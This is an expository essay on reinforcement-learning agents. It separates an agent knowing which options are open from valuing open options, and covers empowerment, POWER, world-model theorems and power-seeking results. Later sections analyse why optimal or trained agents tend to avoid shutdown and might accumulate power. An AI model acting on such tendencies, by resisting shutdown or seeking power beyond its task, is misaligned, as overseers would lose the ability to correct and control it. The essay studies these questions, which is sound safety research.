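# Representing optionality versus being motivated by optionality in learned agents

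## Knowing which options are open and wanting them open

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Some agents learn a single task, while others learn to reach many different goals in the same surroundings. An agent that learns many goals has to learn, in some form, which places it can reach from which others. This knowledge is also relevant to optionality, which is how many different goals the agent can still reach from a state, and how well. A junction, for example, has more optionality than a dead end.

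An agent might head for a junction only if it lies on the way to the agent's goal, or it might favour junctions whatever its goal, because they keep many options open. People seem to do both. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not, and expect most people to prefer owning one even when they have no bottle to open.

This difference matters in practice for machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that money helps with so many goals that agents with very different purposes have reason to acquire it. An agent that keeps options open purely as a means should stop once they no longer serve its task, but an agent that has come to value open options for their own sake has no such reason to stop. Its designers may not be able to detect this from its performance on the tasks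 they set.

Here, saying that an agent "knows" something means only that its network carries the information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This doesn't require feeling, so "wanting" can apply to a program, though it would be the wrong word under rival theories that make pleasure the essence of desire. Without the condition about belief, a stutter would count as a desire to stutter, and an agent with a fixed habit of taking the left-hand door would count as wanting whatever lay behind it.

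### Agents with many goals

A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is a move open to it there. A policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later: each further step of delay multiplies them by γ. The value function gives the discounted reward to expect in total from a state s under a policy π. Up to notation, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, define it as

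V_π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from s.

The optimal value V* is the value under the best possible policy.

A goal-conditioned agent receives a goal as an extra input, so its policy and value function depend on both state and goal. The reward is typically 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. Aubret and colleagues also describe hindsight experience replay, a training method that lets the agent learn about several goals from one trajectory. If the agent set out for one place and ended up in another, it can treat the place it reached as the goal, recompute the reward, and learn how to get there.

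The value function of a goal-conditioned agent comes close to representing what the agent can reach. *ViSA* (2026), a paper on training such agents, sets the reward to (1 − γ) times the probability of arriving at the goal on the next step. The value of an action is then the cumulative reachability of the goal over future steps under the agent's current policy, discounted for delay.

### A hub and a corridor

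In a simple example, an agent starts in a room where one door leads to a hub and another to a corridor. The hub opens onto rooms A, B and C, while the corridor opens only onto A. All doors are one-way, and the agent has to keep moving until it enters A, B or C, where it stays. It gets a reward of 1 for entering its goal room and 0 otherwise.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a reward on the next move counts in full. When B is the goal, the hub has value 1, the corridor has value 0, and the start room has value 0.9, because the best route from there takes two moves. The values are the same when C is the goal. When A is the goal, the hub and corridor both have value 1, and the start room has value 0.9 by either door. An agent that has learned these values has enough information to work out that three goals are attainable from the hub and one from the corridor, though nobody trained it to count them.

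### Three measures of optionality

The plainest measure is the share of goals reachable. For each of N goals, take the probability that the agent attains it from state s when it pursues it, and average:

share(s) = (1/N) · Σ_g P(s, g).

The hub scores (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 and the corridor (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses an average of this type and also the measure log₂ Σ_g P(s, g)^ζ, where the exponent ζ is at least 1. A larger exponent gives less weight to goals that the agent attains unreliably. Two goals that the agent attains half the time count as much as one certain goal at ζ = 1, but half as much at ζ = 2.

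POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues devised to prove theorems about what optimal agents tend to do, replaces the list of goals with a probability distribution over reward functions R. Each reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects on each step it spends there. POWER is then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*(s) − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent doesn't control, and the factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. Suppose each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From the hub, the best policy goes to whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward and stays there, so the hub's POWER is the expected maximum of three draws, 3/4. The corridor leads to only one room, whose expected reward is 1/2, so the corridor's POWER is 1/2.

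These numbers depend on the reward distribution. If one room, chosen uniformly at random, has reward 1 and the others have 0, POWER is 1 for the hub and 1/3 for the corridor, equal to the share of goals reachable from each. If the reward is always in A, POWER is 1 for both.

They also assume that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues observe that some sequence of choices would win a person the lottery, yet it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win it. They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the policies the agent can actually produce instead of the optimal ones. Under this version, the hub is worth only 2/3 to an agent that has not yet discovered the door to C, because that agent is choosing between two rooms.

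Empowerment comes from information theory and does without goals or rewards. It is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. For a single step, Salge and colleagues write it as

𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the action and S′ what the agent observes next, here simply its new state. The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and the maximum runs over all ways p(a) of choosing actions at random. Where every action has one definite outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct states within reach. The hub has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The corridor has log₂ 1 = 0 bits: the agent there will certainly reach A, but it has no choice in the matter.

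Empowerment depends on the number of steps considered. Every goal can be reached from the start room, but the room has only two doors, so its one-step empowerment is one bit, less than the hub's. Over two steps, it has 1.58 bits, like the hub. Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment for requiring a choice of horizon.

A more serious problem is that empowerment counts differences between outcomes even when they are irrelevant to any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a robot either lets a person flip seven switches but blocks the way to all four of the person's goals, or freezes the switches and opens the way. Over three steps, the person has 9 bits of empowerment but no attainable goal when the switches work, compared with about 3.7 bits and the ability to attain any of the four goals when the way is open. Even in randomly generated environments where every outcome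 was a possible goal for somebody, the ranking of states by empowerment had an average correlation of only 0.58 with their ranking by a bound that rises with attainability, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove that in environments with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a minimum on how well an agent there can adapt to an unknown reward, provided that the possible rewards favour no direction over another. Without that condition, the guarantee can vanish. In the building, if every future task lies in A, the hub's 1.58 bits of empowerment give the agent no advantage over the corridor. In continuous environments, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still offer almost no help with a later task. The claim that an agent seeks optionality is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how optionality is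 measured and over which goals.

### Four claims about an agent

Researchers who find optionality somewhere in an agent may be in a position to assert any of four things:

1. The agent's network carries information about optionality.
2. That information affects the agent's choices.
3. It affects them only when it helps the current goal.
4. It affects them even when it does not help the current goal.

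Only the last is motivation by optionality.

A network can contain information that doesn't affect any of its choices. When the agent in the start room has B as its goal, it needs to compare the hub's value for B (1) with the corridor's (0). It doesn't need the values for A and C or the sum over all three, even if a researcher could easily recover that sum with a probe (a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity).

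Optionality becomes useful if the task changes so that the agent learns its goal only after going through the first door, with A, B and C equally likely. The hub now guarantees success, while the corridor gives one chance in three, so a competent agent uses the number of rooms still open to pick the hub. The hub's value is instrumental and comes entirely from the reward it leads to.

An agent motivated by optionality places extra value on states from which it can reach more goals. Suppose an agent scores each door by the value of the state behind it for the current goal, plus an option bonus equal to the share of goals reachable from that state multiplied by a weight w. When w = 0, only the current goal affects the score.

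| Goal | Score of the hub door | Score of the corridor door |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + w | 1 + w/3 |
| B or C | 1 + w | w/3 |

When the goal is B or C, the hub door scores highest at w = 0 and at every positive w, so both kinds of agent take the same route, arrive on the same move and earn the same reward. When the goal is A, the scores tie at w = 0, and any positive w makes the hub door score higher. The reward is still identical, because both routes reach A in two moves. The only evidence of whether w is positive is therefore the route the agent takes to A, since even a perfect record over a million trials would fit either kind of agent.

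An agent with an option bonus never takes the corridor, so a trip through the corridor is strong evidence against a bonus. A trip through the hub is much weaker evidence for one, because an agent with no bonus is indifferent between the routes and may choose by habit. Two of its three goals require the hub door, and training could easily teach it to use that door for everything. The objection about stuttering applies in full here. Moving the hub behind the other door would help, because an agent that pursues open options should switch doors, whereas one acting from habit should keep using the old door until it learns not to. Making the route to the hub longer would also help, because an agent with no bonus would no longer be indifferent.

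An agent may also pass through the hub as a hedge. If its instructions have often changed partway through a task, it has good reason to take that route even when its goal is A, because the goal may soon become B. It is then keeping B open as a means to a goal it may later have. "Helps the current goal" must therefore include preparing for goal changes the agent has reason to expect, and a fair test must make clear to the agent that its goal will not change.

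The last two claims differ in what they imply about how the whole agent behaves as its goals and circumstances vary. Someone who walks to the shop for milk, unlike someone who walks for pleasure, will stay at home if the milk is delivered. Some people doubt that the claims differ in substance, because any agent facing unpredictable tasks does well to keep something in reserve without a particular plan for it, and because every system contains parts that act without a goal. Both points are true, but neither removes the difference, just as the two walkers differ even though no muscle fibre in either has a purpose of its own.

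How much it matters depends on whether the agent can wait. Ji and colleagues describe a hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there, with every trail still open, as "being in control", and one who walks down a trail as "actively exerting control". If the agent in the building can wait in the hub indefinitely, waiting adds a fourth possible outcome and raises the hub's one-step empowerment to 2 bits. A, B and C are dead ends, so they have none. Suppose the agent maximizes the discounted sum of its reward plus w for every bit of empowerment on each step. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 20w and entering the goal room is worth 1, so the agent never leaves the hub if w is above 0.05.

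Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a more general result of this sort. In their definition, a reward function r̂ conflates reward with value when, apart from scale and a constant, it equals (1 − β)r + βV* for some β above 0, where r is the true reward. In their example, an agent must pass through an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 but the value is high, to collect a large reward M. It then lands in a third state from which it rarely escapes. For any fixed β above 0, if M is large enough and escape is rare enough, the policy that maximises r̂ stays in the intermediate state forever and receives −1 per step, the worst possible average. The theorem is about an agent that perfectly optimises a faulty reward function, so it doesn't establish whether an agent trained on a correct one would come to treat means as ends.

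### What "intrinsic" refers to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". For an agent, a state has intrinsic value if the agent still places some value on it when it serves no current goal. An option bonus gives the hub this kind of value.

The term "intrinsic" can cause confusion in reinforcement learning. Aubret and colleagues explain intrinsic motivation with two students, one who does mathematics homework out of interest and one who does it for the grade. They stress that the word concerns why the student acts, not where the reward is located. In practice, though, engineers usually produce such motivation by adding a term to the training reward, for example for novelty or empowerment, and the field calls that term an intrinsic reward. This training signal does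 not determine what the trained agent goes on to pursue. An agent trained with an empowerment term might learn only the way to the hub, and keep walking to the same spot after builders have moved the doors. Conversely, training only on reward for entering the right room might still produce an agent with a positive w.

An option bonus also doesn't require the agent to compute any of the formulas above. Salge and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis that living things behave as if they maximised empowerment from the stronger hypothesis that they actually calculate it, and they propose only the weaker one for biology. An artificial agent might likewise have learned to prefer rooms with many doors. This would be indistinguishable from a preference for optionality in the example building, but in a building where three doors open onto the same cupboard, it would lead the agent to the cupboard.

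## Proofs about what an agent with many goals must know

In the example building, an agent that has learned the values for rooms A, B and C has enough information to work out how many rooms each door leaves open. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result that applies far beyond such small environments. If an agent does well enough at a varied set of goals that take several steps, the transition probabilities of its environment can be worked out from its policy, to within an error that they calculate.

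A transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. With all of these probabilities, a programmer could simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues call any approximation of these probabilities with bounded error a "world model". Common usage is looser. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators.

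### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, and a researcher wants to find that number from the agent's choices alone. The researcher sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways. It can begin with action a and then push the door ten times, returning after each push, with at most k successes. Or it can begin with action b and do the same with more than k successes. The first action commits the agent to one version, and the agent can't influence how many pushes succeed, so it should begin with the action whose version is more likely to come true.

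For k = 6, "more than six" has probability 0.65 and "at most six" has 0.35, so the best first action is b. For k = 7, "at most seven" has probability 0.62 and "more than seven" has 0.38, so the best first action is a. As the researcher raises k from 0, an optimal agent switches from b to a at k = 7, and the estimate is 7/10. The switch happens at the median number of successes, which is never more than one away from the mean, so more pushes give a finer estimate.

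A less competent agent gives a less precise estimate. Richens and colleagues describe competence by a failure rate δ, where the agent's chance of success on every goal in the set is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely version as long as its probability is at least half that of the other. In the sticking door example, such an agent can first switch to a at k = 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

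The same reasoning works for every transition. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, the theorem gives

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here n is the depth of the goals, the largest number of subgoals the agent must meet in order. Each push takes two subgoals, one for getting to the door and one for the outcome, and the first action takes one more, so 50 pushes make a goal of depth 101. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. For δ = 0.5, it is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. So we can recover the probability to within 0.1 even from an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could. For any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper.

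The estimate is unreliable for rare events. Suppose another door opens once in a hundred pushes. The chance that 50 pushes all fail is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so an optimal agent bets on no successes and the estimate is 0. An agent with time to keep pushing could still get out through that door, but in the recovered model it never opens.

### How much depends on the goals

Each of these goals amounts to a question about one transition, so an agent that does well at all of them must, perhaps unsurprisingly, know the transitions. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find this class of goals unnatural and instead study an agent that maximises one ordinary reward function. They initially treat all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about them. In bits,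 this is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits, just enough to write down the policy. A full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities.

An agent with many goals may also need to know very little if all of them are immediate. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal that must be achieved on the next step and still place no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action makes the outcome most likely. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, whether the outcome's probability is 1% or 99%.

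They also tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, and the researchers then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. The latter fell to 0.034 at depth 50 but only to 0.031 at depth 600. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless for them, but the method still worked, which is encouraging. However, each agent already contained an explicit model of the transitions and planned with it, so the experiment supports the claim that choices can reveal a model, but not that training on many goals produces one.

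### Agents with random choices, limited sight and uneven skills

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below 1/2. Without that condition, an agent could toss a coin at every either-or goal and succeed at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices would reveal nothing. Randomness also loosens the bound, from 0.07 to about 0.11 for 50 pushes, P = 0.5 and δ = 0. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes shows that simpler goals suffice, such as a choice between one success and a long run of failures. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

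Cifuentes's theorem holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, and after its first action the agent can meet them by wandering at random. It must know the odds, but it never needs to know where it is. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that couldn't tell states apart would not need to know the odds either.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires good performance only on average across goals, and also proves a result about memory. Nayebi's agents bet on what they will observe after a fixed sequence of actions. If two histories end in the same observation but favor opposite bets by a clear margin, an agent that does well must remember the difference, just as a person in the hall must remember whether they locked the cellar. Yes-or-no bets reveal only which outcome is more likely, so Nayebi recovers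 the probabilities by having the agent compare each event with lotteries of known odds. Goals also cannot force an agent to make distinctions that they never test, so an agent that is never sent to the cellar may not know whether the door locks behind it.

Competence is also uneven. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any imperfect agent that reacts only to its current state and goal will exceed every fixed failure rate below 1 once the goals are deep enough. They therefore assess one transition at a time and certify the agent's model only where the agent does well. In a maze with 625 states, their agent reliably reached a key and a door through certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when it had to reach a pen and paper through uncertified ones. The certificate requires the true transition probability, so it is useful for auditing an agent in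 a known environment but not for mapping an unknown one. Lu, Wu and colleagues also warn against relying on behaviour alone, because where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

### Environments with dead ends

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The example building violates this assumption because its doors are one-way and nobody leaves A, B or C. The proof needs the assumption because the agent has to return to the door for each push. If the agent can pass through only once, no policy can complete ten pushes, so every agent does as well as the best one.

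The assumption also removes much of the reason to count options. A lemma in the proof shows that an agent with unlimited time can then reach any state from any other with certainty. If each goal is to reach some state eventually, the share of goals the agent can reach is 1 from every state. States differ only in how quickly the agent can reach goals from them, and no action can make a state permanently unreachable.

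Cifuentes and Lu and colleagues keep the assumption, as does Nayebi when recovering transition probabilities. Nayebi's bets on observations do not rely on a return trip. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, go further and recover the transition probabilities of finite environments without assuming that every state can be reached from every other. They start from the agent's values instead of its choices. For each goal g, the value Q of taking action a in state s satisfies

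Q(s, a, g) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where r is the reward for arriving in s′. For someone who has the rewards and the agent's values for enough goals, the transition probabilities are the only unknowns left, and the equations determine them.

In the building, with γ = 0.9, a move into the hub has a value of 0.9 for each of the goals A, B and C. A move into the corridor has a value of 0.9 for A and 0 for B and C. A move into room A has a value of 1 for A and 0 for the others. Every destination has a different set of three values, so anyone who knows the agent's values can tell where each door leads. If A were the only goal, moves into the hub and the corridor would both have a value of 0.9, and no one could tell them apart from the values alone.

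Recovery is harder when transitions involve chance. For example, a door that led to the hub with probability about 0.84, and otherwise to A, B or C at random, would have the same three values as a door back to the start room. The general guarantee that Letcher and colleagues prove for transitions involving chance requires at least as many goals as states.

In practice, far fewer goals can be enough. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agents' value estimates were quite inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model of the arm's movements had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model came close to the best possible results on new goals, including reaching a certain speed, although the original agents had trained only on positions.

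### From values to optionality

Transition probabilities determine reachability. One can start from the goal, find the states from which some action may lead there, and work backwards. A goal-conditioned agent's values show reachability more directly. In an environment without chance, an optimal value of 0 means the goal is out of reach, and a positive value shows how many moves away it is. In the building, 1 means one move, 0.9 means two and 0.81 means three. In an environment with chance, the value combines how likely the agent is to arrive with how soon, so 0.81 could also mean an 81% chance of arriving on the next move and no chance after that.

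Averaging the values over N goals gives a measure of optionality:

V̄(s) = (1/N) · Σ_g V*(s, g).

This is 1 for the hub, 1/3 for the corridor and 0.9 for the start room, which leads to the same rooms as the hub but one move later. These numbers equal the three states' POWER when the reward is in a single room chosen uniformly at random.

The order matters because V̄ averages the values only after the best policy is chosen for each goal. If the rewards were averaged first, entering any room would give a reward of 1/3, so the hub and the corridor would both have a value of 1/3 and the hub would lose its advantage. Values for separate goals can therefore contain information about optionality that is missing from the values for their average.

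Two standard designs store the values needed to calculate V̄. One of them, the universal value function, uses a single function, usually a neural network, to represent V(s, g) for every state and goal. To calculate V̄(s), one keeps the state fixed, runs the network once for each goal and averages the results.

Successor features separate what a policy brings about from how much reward it earns. A designer picks some features φ of the states, and the successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of those features that it can expect to collect:

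ψ_π(s) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …].

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then the policy's value is w · ψ_π(s). In the building, let the three features record entry into A, B and C. A policy that goes from the hub to B has successor features (0, 1, 0) at the hub, which show that B is attainable but not whether A or C is. To find the hub's optionality, one also needs the successor features of policies that go to A and to C, and must pick the best policy for each goal before averaging. Letcher and colleagues point out that the method covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features, so features that describe positions cannot generally give values for goals about speed.

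### What the network need not contain

None of this shows that a versatile agent keeps a record of its options. Information that can be worked out from a policy need not be stored in readable form inside the agent. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and testing each with up to 50 values of k takes as many as 100,000 either-or goals. The probabilities are inferred from the agent's choices across all those goals. A huge table that listed a first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem as well as an agent that planned. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

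The agent also does not have to do any averaging, because it needs only the values for its current goal. Researchers can use probes to investigate whether trained networks compute such an average anyway.

### Why the theorem leaves motive open

Richens and colleagues explain their result in terms of an environment, a goal and a policy. Planning uses the environment and the goal to find the policy, and inferring goals from behaviour uses the environment and the policy to find the goal. Their theorem uses the goal and the policy to recover the environment. Because the proof assumes the agent's goal, it cannot also establish what that goal is.

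An option bonus that only breaks ties between equally good routes would leave δ at 0, so the theorem would guarantee an equally accurate model with or without the bonus. A bonus strong enough to keep the agent in a hub forever would make the agent fail at its goals, so the theorem would no longer apply.

Between these extremes, a researcher using the method can mistake a preference for a belief. Suppose action a in the sticking-door test also leads to a hub. An agent with an option bonus might already choose a at k = 6, accepting a lower chance of success in exchange for more options. The researcher, who assumes the agent cares only about its given goal, would then put the probability of the door opening at 0.6, even if the agent's own estimate was exactly 0.7.

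Agents with different goals can also have almost the same model. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to drive a simulated car to four positions and another to reach four velocities. By their error measure, the models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the car's true dynamics, so nobody could have told from the models alone which agent had trained on velocities.

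## Proofs about when keeping options open pays

Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, the choice that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. Their theorem has become a leading argument for expecting capable AI systems to seek power. How much we can infer from it about what any single agent wants depends on what "most" means.

### Counting reward functions

Suppose that one room in the example building is worth 10, another is worth 5 and the third is worth nothing. There are six ways to assign these values to A, B and C. In two of them, A is the best room, and the doors are equally good because both lead there. In the other four, the hub is better than the corridor because the best room is B or C, and only the hub leads to it.

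Turner and colleagues count in the same way. They take a reward function, list every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many arrangements make each action strictly better than its rival. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if its count is at least as high as its rival's for every starting reward function. Probabilities give the same answer here. If the rewards for A, B and C are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so the hub is strictly better with probability 2/3 and ties otherwise.

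The corridor can be the better choice under some reward assignments if the hub and the corridor have rewards of their own. Suppose A is the best room, and passing through the corridor pays 5 while passing through the hub pays nothing. The corridor is then better. Swapping those two rewards makes the hub better, because an agent in the hub can do everything it could have done from the corridor. Each reward assignment that favors the corridor can be paired with a different one that favors the hub, so the corridor is never better under a majority of them. The general theorem requires the same kind of overlap. After the labels of some states are swapped, everything the agent could do after one action must also be possible after the other. Those two actions must also be the only ways into the regions they lead to.

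Shutdown fits this pattern. It is like a third door at the start that leads to a cupboard the agent can never leave. If A, B, C and the cupboard all have different rewards, there are 24 ways to arrange those rewards, and the cupboard is best in only six. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent could settle in several other places, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid ending up in the shutdown state. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes.

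However, the action that leads to more options isn't always better for most reward functions. Suppose the corridor opened onto both A and B, and an extra passage made the route through the hub one move longer. The hub would have a POWER of 3/4 and the corridor 2/3, yet a patient agent would do better to take the corridor whenever A or B was the best room, which is two times in three. Turner and colleagues use a case with these numbers to prove that seeking POWER can be a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER averages how much reward an agent can get, and counting the reward functions that favor each action ignores how much better that action is.

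### Many agents with one goal each

Each agent in this count has its own reward function. The agent that gets the most reward from B takes the hub door to reach it, and would take the corridor if B were there instead. None of these agents values having options, so w, the weight of the option bonus, is 0 for all of them. Similarly, most train passengers from a small town may change at the same junction without valuing the junction itself.

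The word "seek" in the theorem's title describes where an action leads, not why the agent took it. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER.

The theorem holds the environment fixed and varies the agent's reward function. To find an option bonus, a researcher would instead study one agent, vary its goal, and test whether it still favours the hub when going there doesn't serve the goal.

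These two exercises can look alike with a goal-conditioned agent, which acts as each voter in turn. Even if it used the hub door often, each use would still come from the one goal it had at the time. Turner has argued separately that training could make power an end in itself, but that argument depends on how agents learn, which this theorem doesn't cover.

A longer route to the hub would reveal even a small option bonus. In the building with the extra passage and γ = 0.99, an agent whose goal is A goes the long way round for any w above 0.03.

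### Agents that do not act optimally

Real agents rarely find the best policy, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. It applies to any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable towards a set of outcomes if, whenever a setting makes it choose an outcome outside the set, some rearrangement of that setting makes it choose one inside. If n rearrangements do this each time, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to a choice inside the set as outside it.

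In their main illustration, Pac-Man can die at once, eat an apple or eat a cherry, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders and one of the fruits is best in the other four, so n is 2.

A procedure can satisfy the condition without having any goals. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a number from 1 to 6, sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is 1, and keeps him alive otherwise. It satisfies the condition, so it "tends to seek power" in the theorem's sense. A procedure that always chose death would not satisfy the condition.

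The result also depends on what the setting controls. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. Under most settings, a procedure that picks the move with the highest immediate reward will choose a fatal one, because four of the five are fatal. But if the procedure picks the best final outcome, it will climb down under most settings, because a living player can reach far more outcomes.

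A learning algorithm's retargetability depends on how well it explores. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, could not train agents to leave the first room of the game, so no change to the rewards could send them elsewhere. They expect Go-Explore, a later method that explores much better, to be far more retargetable. They also speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, which would make trained agents more likely to seek power as methods improve. This prediction is about how behaviour varies with the reward designers choose, and it would hold even if every trained agent had a w of 0.

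### Goals that fit the training

Designers don't choose rewards at random, and an agent may not learn the goal they intended. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from the goals an agent could have learned. They define the training-compatible goal set as every reward function for which the agent's actions in the training states are optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

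In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent then meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. It receives the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times its reward per step. Shutdown is therefore optimal only if its reward is at least ten times that of every such state. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any of these states makes shutdown suboptimal. Since the agent visited none of the states involved during training, the altered goal fits its training just as well as the original.

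With n rooms available for the swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is at least three quarters for three rooms and at least 99% for 99 rooms.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent learns a goal, and every compatible goal is equally likely. The environment has finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, and γ is high. Finally, the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

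If an agent always used the hub door in training, a reward function with a small bonus for entering the hub explains its behaviour as well as one without, so the compatible set can include an option bonus. But if all compatible goals are equally likely, a general preference for options is extremely improbable. Suppose the new situation contains ten rooms, each with a different number of exits. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank the rooms by reward, and only one matches their ranking by exits. The typical agent in this model avoids shutdown because it prefers a particular room to being shut down, not because it likes having a choice of rooms.

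In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption of equal likelihood. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children. The chance of walking away is higher than one in four, because the person has already learned that theft and cruelty are wrong. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour one in a place it has never seen.

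This is a good reason not to treat n/(n + 1) as a forecast. Krakovna and Kramar call the random choice of goal a simplification and hope that later work will relax it. If networks learn general features, "has many exits" could be one of them, and an agent that came to favour it in training could also favour it in new rooms. An option bonus would then be far more likely than one in 3.6 million, though how likely depends on what training rewards.

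### Options that power cannot rank

These theorems all compare options that differ in a convenient way. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how far we can rank options by power when we know nothing about the agent's goals. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose an option that offers everything another does and something more. Many pairs of options are not related in this way, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose.

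A version of Tarsney's example uses three rooms. One door lets the agent rule out a room, and a coin toss then sends it to one of the other two. Another door lets the agent name a room, which it reaches with probability 3/5, with a 1/5 chance of landing in each of the others. An agent that is happy with any room but one should rule that room out, because this guarantees success, while naming a room succeeds only 4/5 of the time. An agent that is happy with just one room should name it, for a 3/5 chance instead of 1/2. Which door more agents choose therefore depends on whether more of them are happy with two rooms or with only one.

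An option bonus doesn't have this gap, because any formula for optionality ranks every pair. The average chance of reaching a given room is 3/5 behind the naming door and 1/2 behind the other. If w is above 2, even an agent that is easy to please would name a room.

Tarsney's result limits how widely the theorems apply, but it doesn't affect the choice between the hub and the corridor, because the hub offers everything the corridor does. Tarsney also partly defends the theorems, arguing that almost any agent would be tempted by near-absolute power unless its prospects were already very good or pursuing that power had very large drawbacks. Near-absolute power here means the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney therefore expects power to better predict the behaviour of AI systems that have a real chance of such control than that of systems with many rivals.

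### From avoiding shutdown to seeking power

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't establish this conjecture. An agent might lose options by disempowering people, for example because it would have fewer others to interact with. An agent that seeks POWER might also want it to save the whales. And an agent with several goals has to balance them, just as Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank to get it.

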